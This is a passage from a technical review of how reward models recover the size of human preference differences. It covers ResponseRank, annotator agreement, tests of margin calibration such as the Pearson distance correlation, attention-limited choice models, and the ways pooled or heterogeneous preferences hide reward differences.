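| Comparison 3 | $b_3$ over $a_3$ | 1.7 s | 0.9 |
| Comparison 4 | $b_4$ over $a_4$ | 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Anchor | – | – | 0 |

The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of a whole ranking. It fills the places from the top, and the chance that an item comes next is $e^s$ for its score $s$, divided by the sum of $e^s$ over all the items that remain. For this ranking, the probability is

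$$\frac{5.47}{13.30}\times\frac{2.72}{7.83}\times\frac{2.46}{5.11}\times\frac{1.65}{2.65}\approx 0.043,$$

and the loss is $-\log 0.043$, or about 3.15. If the model swapped the margins of the first and last comparisons, it would still prefer the right answer in all four. The Bradley-Terry loss would therefore stay the same, but the ranking's probability would fall to 0.7% and its loss would rise to 5.0.

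Comparisons 2 and 3 took equally long, so their response times don't determine their order. Kaufmann and colleagues put tied comparisons in separate rankings during training.

The anchor teaches the model which answer is better, because a positive margin places a comparison above zero. If a group contains only one comparison, with margin $s$, the probability of the ranking is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+e^0}=\sigma(s),$$

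which is the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can therefore train on comparisons with and without a strength signal together, by putting each comparison that lacks one in a group of its own.

A ranking doesn't determine the spacing between margins. Doubling every margin in the example raises the ranking's probability from 4.3% to 12.4%, and larger multiples raise it further. As with the other methods that use only an order, the sizes of the margins depend on what the model generalises from similar pairs and on when training stops.

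Mistakes in the order also do more harm in long rankings. Suppose a ranking has four comparisons, and their margins all start at zero and can be adjusted independently. The first training step raises the top three margins but makes the fourth negative, so the model briefly scores the wrong answer higher in that comparison. In a ranking of two comparisons, both margins rise. This may help explain why Kaufmann and colleagues found that rankings of two were more robust to noisy signals.

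### Results with simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial items with known rewards. Each run had 50 training comparisons, and the simulated annotators chose faster when the reward difference was larger. In one condition, they multiplied the response times in each of five groups by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons when the simulated choices and times contain no other noise.

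| Method | Same speed in every group | Different speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, without times | 77.2% | 77.7% |
| Regression on times, using the correct formula | 83.2% | 64.2% |
| ResponseRank, one group for all comparisons | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ResponseRank, separate groups | 81.5% | 82.1% |

The regression converts each response time directly into a reward difference. It is the best method when everyone follows the formula it assumes and the worst when response speeds vary. Using separate groups did not hurt ResponseRank's performance when everyone followed the formula, and it made ResponseRank useful when speeds varied.

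When simulated annotators differed in speed, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final accuracy using 61–83% of the data. Its gain was smallest when a drift-diffusion process generated both choices and response times, where it reached 77.7% final accuracy and Bradley-Terry reached 76.3%. That simulation is the most realistic, so real response times will probably help less than the noise-free results suggest.

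### Results with human annotators

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset records how long they took. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They took the direction of each preference from one randomly chosen judgement per pair and tried three signals of its strength. The table gives averages over 30 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

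| Training method | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 52.6 ± 1.0% | 78.4 ± 0.9% |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 55.6 ± 0.9% | 80.0 ± 0.7% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 53.2 ± 1.2% | 79.2 ± 0.8% |
| ResponseRank, response time | 47.2 ± 2.0% | 74.0 ± 1.9% |

Agreement added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, mainly on safety, mathematics and a category that tests how models handle equally good answers. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time made the reward model 5.4 points worse than using no strength signal.

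### What the agreement score measures

The agreement score already includes stated strength. Let $n_c^+$ and $n_s^+$ be the numbers of clear and slight preferences for one answer, and $n_c^-$ and $n_s^-$ the numbers for the other. With $N$ annotators, the score is

$$\frac{(n_c^+-n_c^-)+0.5\,(n_s^+-n_s^-)}{N}.$$

Three clear preferences for one answer and one slight preference for the other give an average of $(3-0.5)/4=0.625$. Four slight preferences for the same answer give 0.5. The improvement could therefore come from combining several people's judgements of strength, as well as from counting how many chose each answer.

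The Bradley-Terry baseline used only one of the four judgements, so part of the advantage could come from the extra information. To test this, Kaufmann and colleagues used the agreement scores as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss. This raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The extra judgements helped much more when used as an order than as exact targets, perhaps because a score of 0.625 need not correspond to a particular probability of choice.

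With annotator agreement as its measure of strength, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's final score on RewardBench 2 using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgements, so it used $0.7\times4=2.8$ times as many judgements as labelling every pair in the full set once. A developer paying for new annotations would have to compare this with spending the same money on more pairs.

Disagreement doesn't always mean that two answers are close in value. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces most disagreements in human-labelled datasets to causes such as vague prompts and differing tastes in style, not to random error. If two annotators strongly prefer a short answer and two strongly prefer a detailed one, the agreement score is zero. Conversely, annotators may all agree on correcting a spelling mistake that hardly matters.

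### Why stated strength and response time did less

MultiPref's annotators could describe a preference only as slight or clear, so ResponseRank could learn from these labels only by pairing a slight preference with a clear one from the same annotator. Slight preferences were more common, and about a third of the comparisons could not be paired and were trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Kaufmann and colleagues also regard self-reported preference strength as noisy. The weak result may therefore reflect the two-level scale more than a problem with asking for strength in general.

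Using agreement as a stand-in for true preference strength, the researchers found a correlation of only −0.05 between strength and response time, or −0.08 when they compared times within each annotator. They attribute the failure of response time to the clock running while annotators also rated the strength of their preference, judged several aspects of the answers and justified their choices.

Longer texts took longer to judge, with a typical correlation of 0.47 between length and time for the same annotator. They also had slightly less agreement, so part of the already weak signal came from length. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation between time and agreement to −0.05 again. Finer groups left more comparisons without a partner, so dividing this dataset further was unlikely to help.

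### When each signal is worth collecting

Payments are the best of these signals when a developer has to weigh improvements on different prompts against each other and needs the ratios between them. They add little to the labelling time, since annotators have already read both answers. The developer should have all annotators price a shared set of pairs, and check some stated payments against real ones before relying on the amounts. Asking whether a preference is clear or slight takes even less effort, and it suits a developer who needs only a rough order.

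Annotator agreement is most useful when a dataset already has several judgements per pair, for example because the developer collected them to check quality. The dataset needs to keep the individual judgements and any written reasons, because a single combined label can't distinguish a pair that annotators are indifferent about from one on which they have opposing preferences.

Response times are easy to record, but they are worth using only if they measure just the time spent choosing. Annotators could read both answers first, then press one key to start the clock and another to choose, and do any other tasks afterwards. The developer could then test the times on pairs with repeated labels before using the times in training. It takes about 600 pairs to distinguish a correlation of 0.08 from zero, so if a pilot with several hundred pairs shows no relationship, the times are probably too weak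 to use.

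## Checking whether recovered margins are right

In most of the methods so far, the size of a margin depends partly on something other than human judgement, such as the length of training or the strength of a penalty. Developers therefore need to test margins before relying on them. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure the size of margins, because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks each pair correctly, so it can't show whether the gaps are the right size. Suppose a reward model ranks three pairs correctly, with gaps of 0.5, 1 and 3. Doubling the gaps to 1, 2 and 6 or squaring them to 0.25, 1 and 9 leaves accuracy at 100%. Doubling only changes the unit, but squaring can change which of two language models is judged better. If one does better on a single pair with a gap of 3 and the other does better on four pairs with gaps of 1,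 the second should win by 4 to 3. With squared gaps, the first wins by 9 to 4.

Reward models with nearly the same accuracy may also have different effects in training. Kaufmann and colleagues trained simulated cars to merge into traffic, using reward models fitted with either ResponseRank or Bradley-Terry. The ResponseRank models ordered 84.3% of validation pairs correctly, and the Bradley-Terry models 84.5%. The cars trained with ResponseRank earned a slightly higher true reward, 12.1 compared with 11.6, and also did better at three levels of added noise. The researchers suggest that ResponseRank spaced the rewards better. But each figure averages only five runs, and in a walking simulation ResponseRank led to a lower final reward in three of four conditions despite being more accurate.

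### When the true rewards are known

In a simulation, the developer sets the true rewards and can compare the margins with them directly. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation (PDC) for this purpose. With true rewards $u$, predicted rewards $\hat u$ and two items $X$ and $X'$ drawn at random, it is

$$\rho_{\text{PDC}} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(|u(X)-u(X')|,\; |\hat u(X)-\hat u(X')|\big).$$

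For example, suppose answers A, B, C and D to one prompt are worth 0, 1, 3 and 7. The gaps for the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD are then 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4. A reward model that scores the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives gaps of 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, and the correlation between the two lists of gaps is 0.81. The table compares this model with three others.

| Scores for A, B, C and D | Accuracy | PDC |
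|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6, 14 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 0.81 |
| 1, 0, 3, 7 | 83% | 0.93 |
| 0, −1, −3, −7 | 0% | 1.00 |

Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the PDC. A value of 1 means that the predicted distances are perfectly proportional to the true ones, and 0 means that the model has learned nothing about distance, however accurate it is. The PDC does not measure direction, so the last model in the table scores 1 even though it ranks the answers backwards. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore recommend using the PDC alongside accuracy.

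The definition applies to any two items, but a language reward model's scores contain an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so a developer should compare only answers to the same prompt.

If each prompt has only two answers, the PDC can also miss compressed ratios between gaps. In the earlier example of a margin term, pairs assigned 1, 2 and 3 ended up with gaps of 6, 7 and 8. If 1, 2 and 3 were the true differences, the PDC would be 1, although the largest gap is only 1.3 times the smallest instead of three times. Plotting the predicted gaps against the true ones reveals the problem, because the line crosses the vertical axis at 5 instead of 0. With three or more answers per prompt, adding the same amount to every gap is impossible, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C.

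The main obstacle is that real preference data contain no true rewards. Developers can use ratings or stated payments instead, but the correlation then measures agreement with those substitutes, including their errors.

### A high rank correlation with a low linear one

Comparing Spearman and Pearson correlations can show whether a model has learned the order of the preferences but not their spacing. If five preferences have strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives them margins of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 50, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.79.

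This pattern appears in the results of Chittepu and colleagues. Their model trained with iterative sampling, in which every preference appears equally often as the stronger one, had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with UltraFeedback's score gaps but a Pearson correlation of only 0.24. They conclude that the model ranks preferences correctly but that its margins have a nonlinear relationship with the score gaps. A Spearman correlation of 0.37 is too low to support the first claim, because it means that the model puts many preferences in the wrong order of strength.

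Besides a curved relationship, a few extreme margins could also lower the Pearson correlation more than the Spearman. Mistakes on the strongest preferences, where this model was less accurate, could have the same effect. Unlike the PDC, these correlations keep the sign of the margin, so a strong preference in the wrong order counts as a large negative margin.

A developer could distinguish the causes by sorting held-out pairs into bands by score gap and plotting the average margin in each band. If the averages rise steadily along a curve, the developer can fit that curve on half of the pairs and use it to rescale the margins on the other half. Rescaling can improve the spacing, but an increasing curve can't change the order, so the Spearman correlation would still be 0.37.

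### Predicting held-out grades

A developer can use graded labels to test the margins without knowing the true rewards. The developer holds out some of the labels, predicts each one from the margin and counts how often the prediction is exact or within one level. If the reward model has no thresholds, the developer can fit them on some of the held-out labels and test them on the rest.

The results depend on the dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues report in their introduction that their models predict held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time. On a separate test set, the figure is 72.5%.

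| Measure | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, training pairs | about 85% | 60.2% |
| Exact, held-out pairs | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Within one level, training pairs | about 95% | 95.7% |
| Within one level, held-out pairs | about 85% | 72.5% |

The held-out HelpSteer3 pairs are a validation set, and the held-out HelpSteer2 pairs are a test set of 448. The margin of error for 448 pairs is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. Afsharrad and colleagues don't explain it, but their figures suggest some possible reasons.

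Exact accuracy is about 25 points lower on HelpSteer2 even for training pairs, so part of the difference exists before the model is tested on new data. The HelpSteer2 model trained for five epochs, while the main experiments used eight. Many of HelpSteer3's grades are also close to "better", which makes them easier to guess. Accuracy within one level is nearly identical for the two datasets on training pairs, but it falls by 23 points on new HelpSteer2 pairs and only 10 on new HelpSteer3 pairs. HelpSteer3 is several times larger, so a model trained on it should generalise better. The researchers also used validation accuracy to choose which version of each model to keep, so the validation results may be slightly too high.

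These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. On HelpSteer2, for example, always predicting a tie gets 55% within one level. A stricter baseline would take the direction of each preference from the reward model and always predict the most common strength. If most of the grades are "better", that baseline could score well without any information about how strong each preference is.

A developer can test margins separately from direction by keeping only the held-out pairs that the model orders correctly, then drawing two with different grades. The pair with the stronger grade should have the larger margin. This test requires no thresholds, and random margins would pass it 50% of the time. It can't show whether margins are right within the top category, because all pairs there have the same grade.

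### Asking again and asking other people

A model can't predict labels perfectly if the annotators themselves are inconsistent. To find out how consistent they are, a developer can ask the same people to grade the same pairs again after a few weeks. If the first and second sets of grades have a correlation of $\rho$, and the errors on the two occasions are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(\text{margin},\text{grade}) \le \sqrt{\rho}.$$

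If repeated grades correlate at 0.49, no set of margins can be expected to correlate above 0.7 with a single set of grades. A model whose margins correlate at 0.35 has reached half of that limit, which means they correlate at 0.5 with the stable part of the annotators' judgements.

Annotators who remember their first judgement will seem more consistent than they are. Swapping the order of the answers on the screen reduces this problem and also shows whether position affects the grades. But repetition can't detect a lasting bias, because someone who always exaggerates differences in style will do so both times.

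Testing on new annotators helps detect such habits. If the same people grade the training pairs and the test pairs, a model can score well by learning their personal tastes. The developer should hold out some annotators completely and calculate the correlation between margins and grades separately for each one, so that differences in how people use the scale don't affect the result.

The test prompts should also be new. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside 2,000 of MultiPref's pairs at random, but the dataset has only about half as many prompts as pairs, so many test prompts probably also appear in training with different answers. A result on such a test set is weaker evidence about new prompts than a result on a separate benchmark.

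### Training on shuffled strengths

An improvement after adding strength information doesn't prove that the information caused it. The new method may also change the loss function, the batches or how quickly the model overfits. A developer can test this by keeping the direction of every preference, shuffling the strengths among the pairs and retraining.

Kaufmann and colleagues did this in their simulations by shuffling the response times. The table shows the average PDC when simulated annotators worked at different speeds.

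| Simulated choices and times | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank, shuffled times | ResponseRank, correct times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other noise | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random noise in both | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Shuffling the times sharply reduces the PDC, so ResponseRank does use the information in them. However, this drop overstates how useful that information is, because using shuffled times is worse than ignoring times. A developer therefore also needs to compare ResponseRank with Bradley-Terry, which ignores times. Without other noise, ResponseRank's PDC with correct times is 0.40 higher than with shuffled times but only 0.14 higher than Bradley-Terry's.

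The control is even more informative on human data. For MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons into random pairs and ranked the two in each pair at random. The table compares training on these random rankings with training on actual strength signals, with 95% confidence intervals over 30 runs.

| Training method | MultiPref test accuracy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, three epochs | 70.9 ± 0.5% | 52.6 ± 1.0% |
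| Bradley-Terry, two epochs | 74.2 ± 0.5% | 51.1 ± 2.0% |
| ResponseRank, random strengths | 72.2 ± 0.5% | 47.7 ± 1.7% |
| ResponseRank, response time | 72.4 ± 0.5% | 47.2 ± 2.0% |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 73.9 ± 0.5% | 53.2 ± 1.2% |

On MultiPref's test set, using response time as the measure of preference strength beat three epochs of Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, but using random strengths beat it by 1.3. The gain from response time is therefore weak evidence that quick choices indicate strong preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry overfits to MultiPref in the third epoch, while the ranking loss has a regularising effect even when the rankings are random. Stopping Bradley-Terry after two epochs gave a larger improvement than response time or random strengths, and matched stated strength.

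The three-epoch baseline may be weak on this test because the researchers chose their training settings using RewardBench 2. On that benchmark, random strengths scored 4.9 points below three-epoch Bradley-Terry, while annotator agreement scored 3.0 points above it. Agreement also passes the stricter comparison on MultiPref. With half the training data, it reached 75.4%, compared with 74.2% for two epochs of Bradley-Terry.

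How the batches are composed can also affect the result. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry on batches arranged for the agreement rankings, its accuracy on MultiPref rose by 0.9 points, although the loss contained no strength information. The control should therefore use the same batches as the method being tested. It should also use rankings of the same length, because longer random rankings do more harm.

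### Comparing the size of errors

Some evaluations also measure how badly a model gets a pair wrong. Afsharrad and colleagues measured how far the worse answer's score exceeded the better one's on every RewardBench pair that a model put in the wrong order. The average was 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for their ordinal model. They call this an 87% reduction in error severity and evidence of better calibration.

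They used raw scores, however, and the two models' scores may not be in the same unit. The ordinal model's penalty on thresholds keeps its rewards small, as their own experiments show, while plain Bradley-Terry training has no such penalty. Dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would change no ranking, but it would reduce the model's average error to 0.50 and its largest error from about 20 to about 2.6, close to the ordinal model's largest error of about 2.5. The apparent improvement in severity could therefore come entirely from the difference in units.

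A fairer measure divides the average gap on wrongly ordered pairs by the average gap on all pairs. If the average gap on all pairs were 7.6 for the Bradley-Terry model and 1 for the ordinal model, both would score 0.50, so neither would make relatively larger errors. The published results don't include these averages. The number of errors, which doesn't depend on the unit, fell from 433 to 282, though each model was trained only once.

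Even after normalisation, this measures only the model's confidence in its mistakes. If a reward model slightly preferred a lethal dose to a safe one, the error would count as small. To measure how serious the mistakes are, a developer should look at the grades or payments people gave for the wrongly ordered pairs.

### Choosing an independent judge

Developers can also train a language model with the recovered margins and have a judge compare its answers with those of a baseline. Good answers are only indirect evidence that the margins are right, and even weaker evidence if the judge was trained on the data used to recover the margins.

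In Chittepu and colleagues' main experiments, the strength labels came from UltraFeedback's scores, and the judge, UltraRM, was also trained on UltraFeedback. If those scores overvalue long answers, for example, the margins and the judge may both favour long answers, which would raise the win rate without any improvement that people would notice.

Chittepu and colleagues checked UltraRM against GPT-4.1-mini, and the two agreed on 69% of 512 prompts. This is some reassurance for the main experiments but is less useful for their other experiment, in which GPT-4.1-mini supplied the preference-over-preference labels.

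They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which doesn't rely on UltraRM. The table shows how far their method, with random sampling, outperformed DPO with the score gaps as margin terms. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Source of the strength labels | Lead according to UltraRM | Lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback scores | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.3 points | 0.7 points |

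The two columns use different opponents, so the leads are not directly comparable. Still, the 5.3-point lead is well outside the reported error ranges, while the 0.7-point lead is smaller than either method's error range. The separate benchmark therefore supports the claim that both methods improve on plain DPO, which scored about 3 points lower, but it provides little evidence that GPT-4.1-mini's labels are better than the score gaps.

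## What human labels cannot reveal about reward differences

On real data, the tests in the previous section compare margins with additional human judgements. If those judgements have the same fault as the training labels, a margin can pass every test and still be wrong. More labels of the same kind don't help, because they only measure the same choice rates more precisely.

### Importance and ease of noticing

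Whitfill and Slocum describe two improvements that nearly everyone would choose. One removes an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Both have a choice rate near 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them about the same margin.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A fluent answer may contain one wrong dose that most annotators miss. If they split evenly between it and a correct answer, the margin is 0 even though the true difference is large. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. In his model, the log-odds of choosing the first answer are

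$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \kappa\, d.$$

Here $d$ is the reward difference that an annotator would find after considering all the relevant evidence. The attention weight $\kappa$ measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default $\eta$ is a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to value, such as its position on the screen. The weight and the default can differ for every pair.

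Suppose people choose one answer over another 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. With no default, a reward difference of 2 and an attention weight of 1 fit this rate, but so do a difference of 0.5 and a weight of 4. By Xing's Proposition 3, any rewards that rank the more popular answer first in every pair fit the data perfectly with some set of attention weights. If defaults are possible, any rewards at all fit. For example, a reward difference of −1, a weight of 1 and a default of 3 also give log-odds of 2, even though the more popular answer then has the lower reward.

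Uneven attention can reverse a learned ranking even when most people choose correctly on every pair. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but A's advantages are hard to see. At one setting, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores above A because people choose B over C much more often than they choose A over C.

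### What could separate attention from value

If every pair has the same attention weight and no default, the labels reveal the true reward differences up to a choice of unit, because the log-odds are those differences multiplied by one constant. A default that works like a score, such as a liking for familiar formats, is harder to rule out. Bradley-Terry scores can represent it perfectly, so the model fits well even though its scores partly reflect format rather than value.

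It is a strong assumption that all raters pay equal attention. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. One step in the gap changed the log-odds by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70, six times as much, for the most sensitive.

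Xing suggests recording response times as a second source of evidence. In the same experiment, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. A single choice provided 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, while its response time provided 0.035 bits. Both are small, since identifying one of four possible sizes can take up to 2 bits.

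Xing concludes that response time can separate a near-tie from a large difference that people missed. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it showed a visible difference on every trial and never varied how visible it was. In the drift-diffusion model, the choice and the response time both depend on the evidence the annotator perceives. Someone who misses a wrong dose in one answer should therefore decide about as slowly as someone comparing two equally good answers. Response times can help measure differences that people perceive, but they probably can't reveal differences that nobody noticed.

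Changing how much attention annotators give to a difference is a more direct test. A developer could show them a pharmacist's note about the dose and ask them to choose again. If the choice rate rises from 50% to 98%, the difference was hidden before. Xing argues that methods that help people check AI output are useful to the extent that they raise the attention weight on the comparisons that matter.

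Better attention corrects the direction of a preference, but it also moves the choice rate towards 100%, where the rate for the spelling correction already is. So the developer still has to ask about the size of the preference, for instance by asking how much annotators would pay for each correction. Annotators would still need the note, because one who misses the wrong dose would pay nothing to correct it.

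### How pooling hides disagreement

If 60% of people firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer answer B, the pooled margin is $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.4. That looks like near-indifference, although nobody is indifferent. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous binary labels determine only the average direction of preference on a pair. The table applies their model to three populations that produce the same labels.

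| Population | Choices for A | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer when asked again | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, and picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A and 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The first two columns of figures are identical, so even unlimited anonymous labels can't distinguish the populations. Asking the same annotators again shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, provided they don't remember their first answer. Letting annotators decline to choose shows how many were guessing. Saravanan and colleagues prove that identifying both quantities requires both repeated answers and the option to decline.

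This is expensive to do for every pair. The simulation used 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 judgements with the option to decline. Its data also came from the model behind the proofs, so the results don't show how well the method works on people.

Even complete data on who picks what would not show how strongly each person prefers their choice. In the second population, people who prefer A might each gain 1 from getting it instead of B, while those who prefer B might each lose 10. The average reward difference would then be $0.6\times1-0.4\times10=-3.4$. B would be much better on average, but the pooled margin would still be 0.4 in favour of A.

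The problem remains even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user and summaries of three lengths.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
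| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, yet people choose them over long ones 50.3% of the time. The first type prefers long to medium by 3, which moves their choice rate 45 percentage points from an even split. Each of the other types prefers medium by only 1, but this still moves their choice rate 23 points, so together they narrowly outweigh the first type. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

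The result of training can also depend on the other answers in the dataset. In a second example from Shirali and colleagues, three answers have average values of 5, 4.5 and 4 across two types of user. DPO ranks the best answer first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but ranks the second-best first when the third makes up 4%, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

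Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average reward across users from anonymous comparisons. A developer needs that average to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. The pooled labels are enough for a developer who only wants to follow the majority on each pair.

### Identifying types of annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one binary label from each annotator is not enough to identify groups of annotators with different preferences, even with infinitely many annotators. Suppose half of the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. For any two answers that differ only in length, the labels split 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

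A single choice among three answers can distinguish a population that is split over length from one that doesn't care about it. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer are worth −2, 0 and 2 to half of the annotators, and 2, 0 and −2 to the rest. About 44% will pick the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. A population that didn't care about length would pick each a third of the time.

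Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics that generalises this example. If infinitely many annotators each make one choice from at least three options, their choices identify the whole distribution of preferences, even without complete rankings. The theorem assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that choices follow the logistic formula. It also requires the answers to vary enough in every feature, the annotators' tastes to be unrelated to the answers they see, and very extreme tastes to be rare.

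Many binary labels from the same annotator can also reveal reward differences, if they give choice rates on at least as many sufficiently different pairs as the reward has features. A realistic reward model has very many features, but annotators in HelpSteer3 averaged only 20 to 30 judgements each.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and the method inferred the types and trained one model per type. The table shows how often the best of these models ordered answers correctly for each type.

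| Training data | First opposite | Second opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known, with more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The choice among three helped the opposite types, as the theory predicts, but it closed less than a third of the gap to the models trained with known types. Part of the improvement may come from the extra data, since a choice among three gives two comparisons and a choice between two gives only one.

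The theorem assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so it doesn't account for differences in annotators' attention. A careless annotator with strong preferences looks like a careful one with weak preferences.

Knowing the types also does not settle how to train on their labels. Shirali and colleagues constructed a loss that needs no separate reward model and finds the best single policy when every type labels every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no such loss can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their scores, which takes more computation.

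### Connecting prompts and domains

Subtracting two scores for the same prompt removes the arbitrary offset, but margins on different prompts may still have different units. Suppose programmers who run the code they are judging have an attention weight of 2, while lay annotators judging medical answers have a weight of 0.5. A coding improvement worth 1 then gives log-odds of 2, and a medical improvement worth 3 gives 1.5. The coding improvement seems larger, although it is worth a third as much.

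Comparisons within each domain can be perfectly consistent even if the two domains' margins are in different units, so they contain no sign of the mismatch. A reward model that covers both domains will still produce margins that developers can add or subtract as if they shared a unit. The relation between the two scales then comes from the assumption of equal attention, or from how the model happens to generalise.

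To find the right conversion, developers need judgements that span the domains. Someone could say how many times larger the medical improvement is than the coding one, or state a payment for each. If the attention weight is constant within each domain, one reliable ratio is enough to connect two domains, and nine can connect ten. Developers can then check a tenth ratio against the others. For example, if a medical improvement is worth three times a coding improvement, and the coding improvement is worth twice a poetry improvement, the medical improvement should be worth six times the poetry one.

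Attention probably also varies between prompts in the same domain. For example, a typing error in one program may be obvious, while a security flaw in the next is very hard to notice. If attention does vary this way, nine ratios would not be enough, and the developer would need connections between much smaller groups of prompts, or between individual pairs.

ResponseRank, the method from Kaufmann and colleagues, uses response times as an indirect signal of preference strength, but it compares them only within groups of similar comparisons. If developers group by domain, no ranking includes comparisons from two domains, so the response times can't show whether a preference in one domain is stronger than a preference in another.

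The amounts annotators say they would pay for better answers can put reward differences from two domains on a common scale only if annotators see what is wrong with the worse answers in both domains and care about fixing it as much as the developer does.

### When no set of scores fits

So far we have assumed that a true reward difference exists, but it may not if preferences run in a circle. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that this can happen when different qualities dominate different comparisons. An annotator might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone, and C over A because it is shorter, in which case no three rewards can reproduce those choices.

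Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He left out ties and kept 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. About 4.2% of the squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes, didn't fit any set of scores. Noise alone would give 2.5% on average, and would produce a result this large less than 1% of the time.

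This is fairly good evidence against exact scores for whole models, but weak evidence that people have circular preferences about answers. No single loop stood out, and counting ties as half a win for each model raised the p-value to 0.06. The votes also combine many people and prompts, and pooled votes can form a circle even when each person has a consistent ranking. If three people rank three models from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A.

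Log-odds can fail to add up even when preferences don't form a cycle. In Xing's example with uneven attention, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C. If they added up, people would choose A over C 92% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time. The majority still prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C.

After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of 1 bit. Scores are therefore a good approximation for these data on average, though they could be much worse for particular prompts.

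Annotators might also consistently prefer one answer without having a stable view of how much better it is. An annotator who has just graded ten spelling corrections may call a factual correction "much better", but call the same correction "slightly better" after seeing ten dangerous medical errors. Evidence on price anchors for consumer goods makes this plausible, but there seems to be no comparable experiment on AI answers. Developers could run one by showing the same pairs to two groups of annotators after different sets of examples. If the grades differed, developers could randomise the order to get a stable average, but that average would depend on the mix of examples they chose.

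In Shirali and colleagues' example, the dependence on sampled answers comes from fitting one score to a mixed population. It would occur even if nobody's judgement changed with context.

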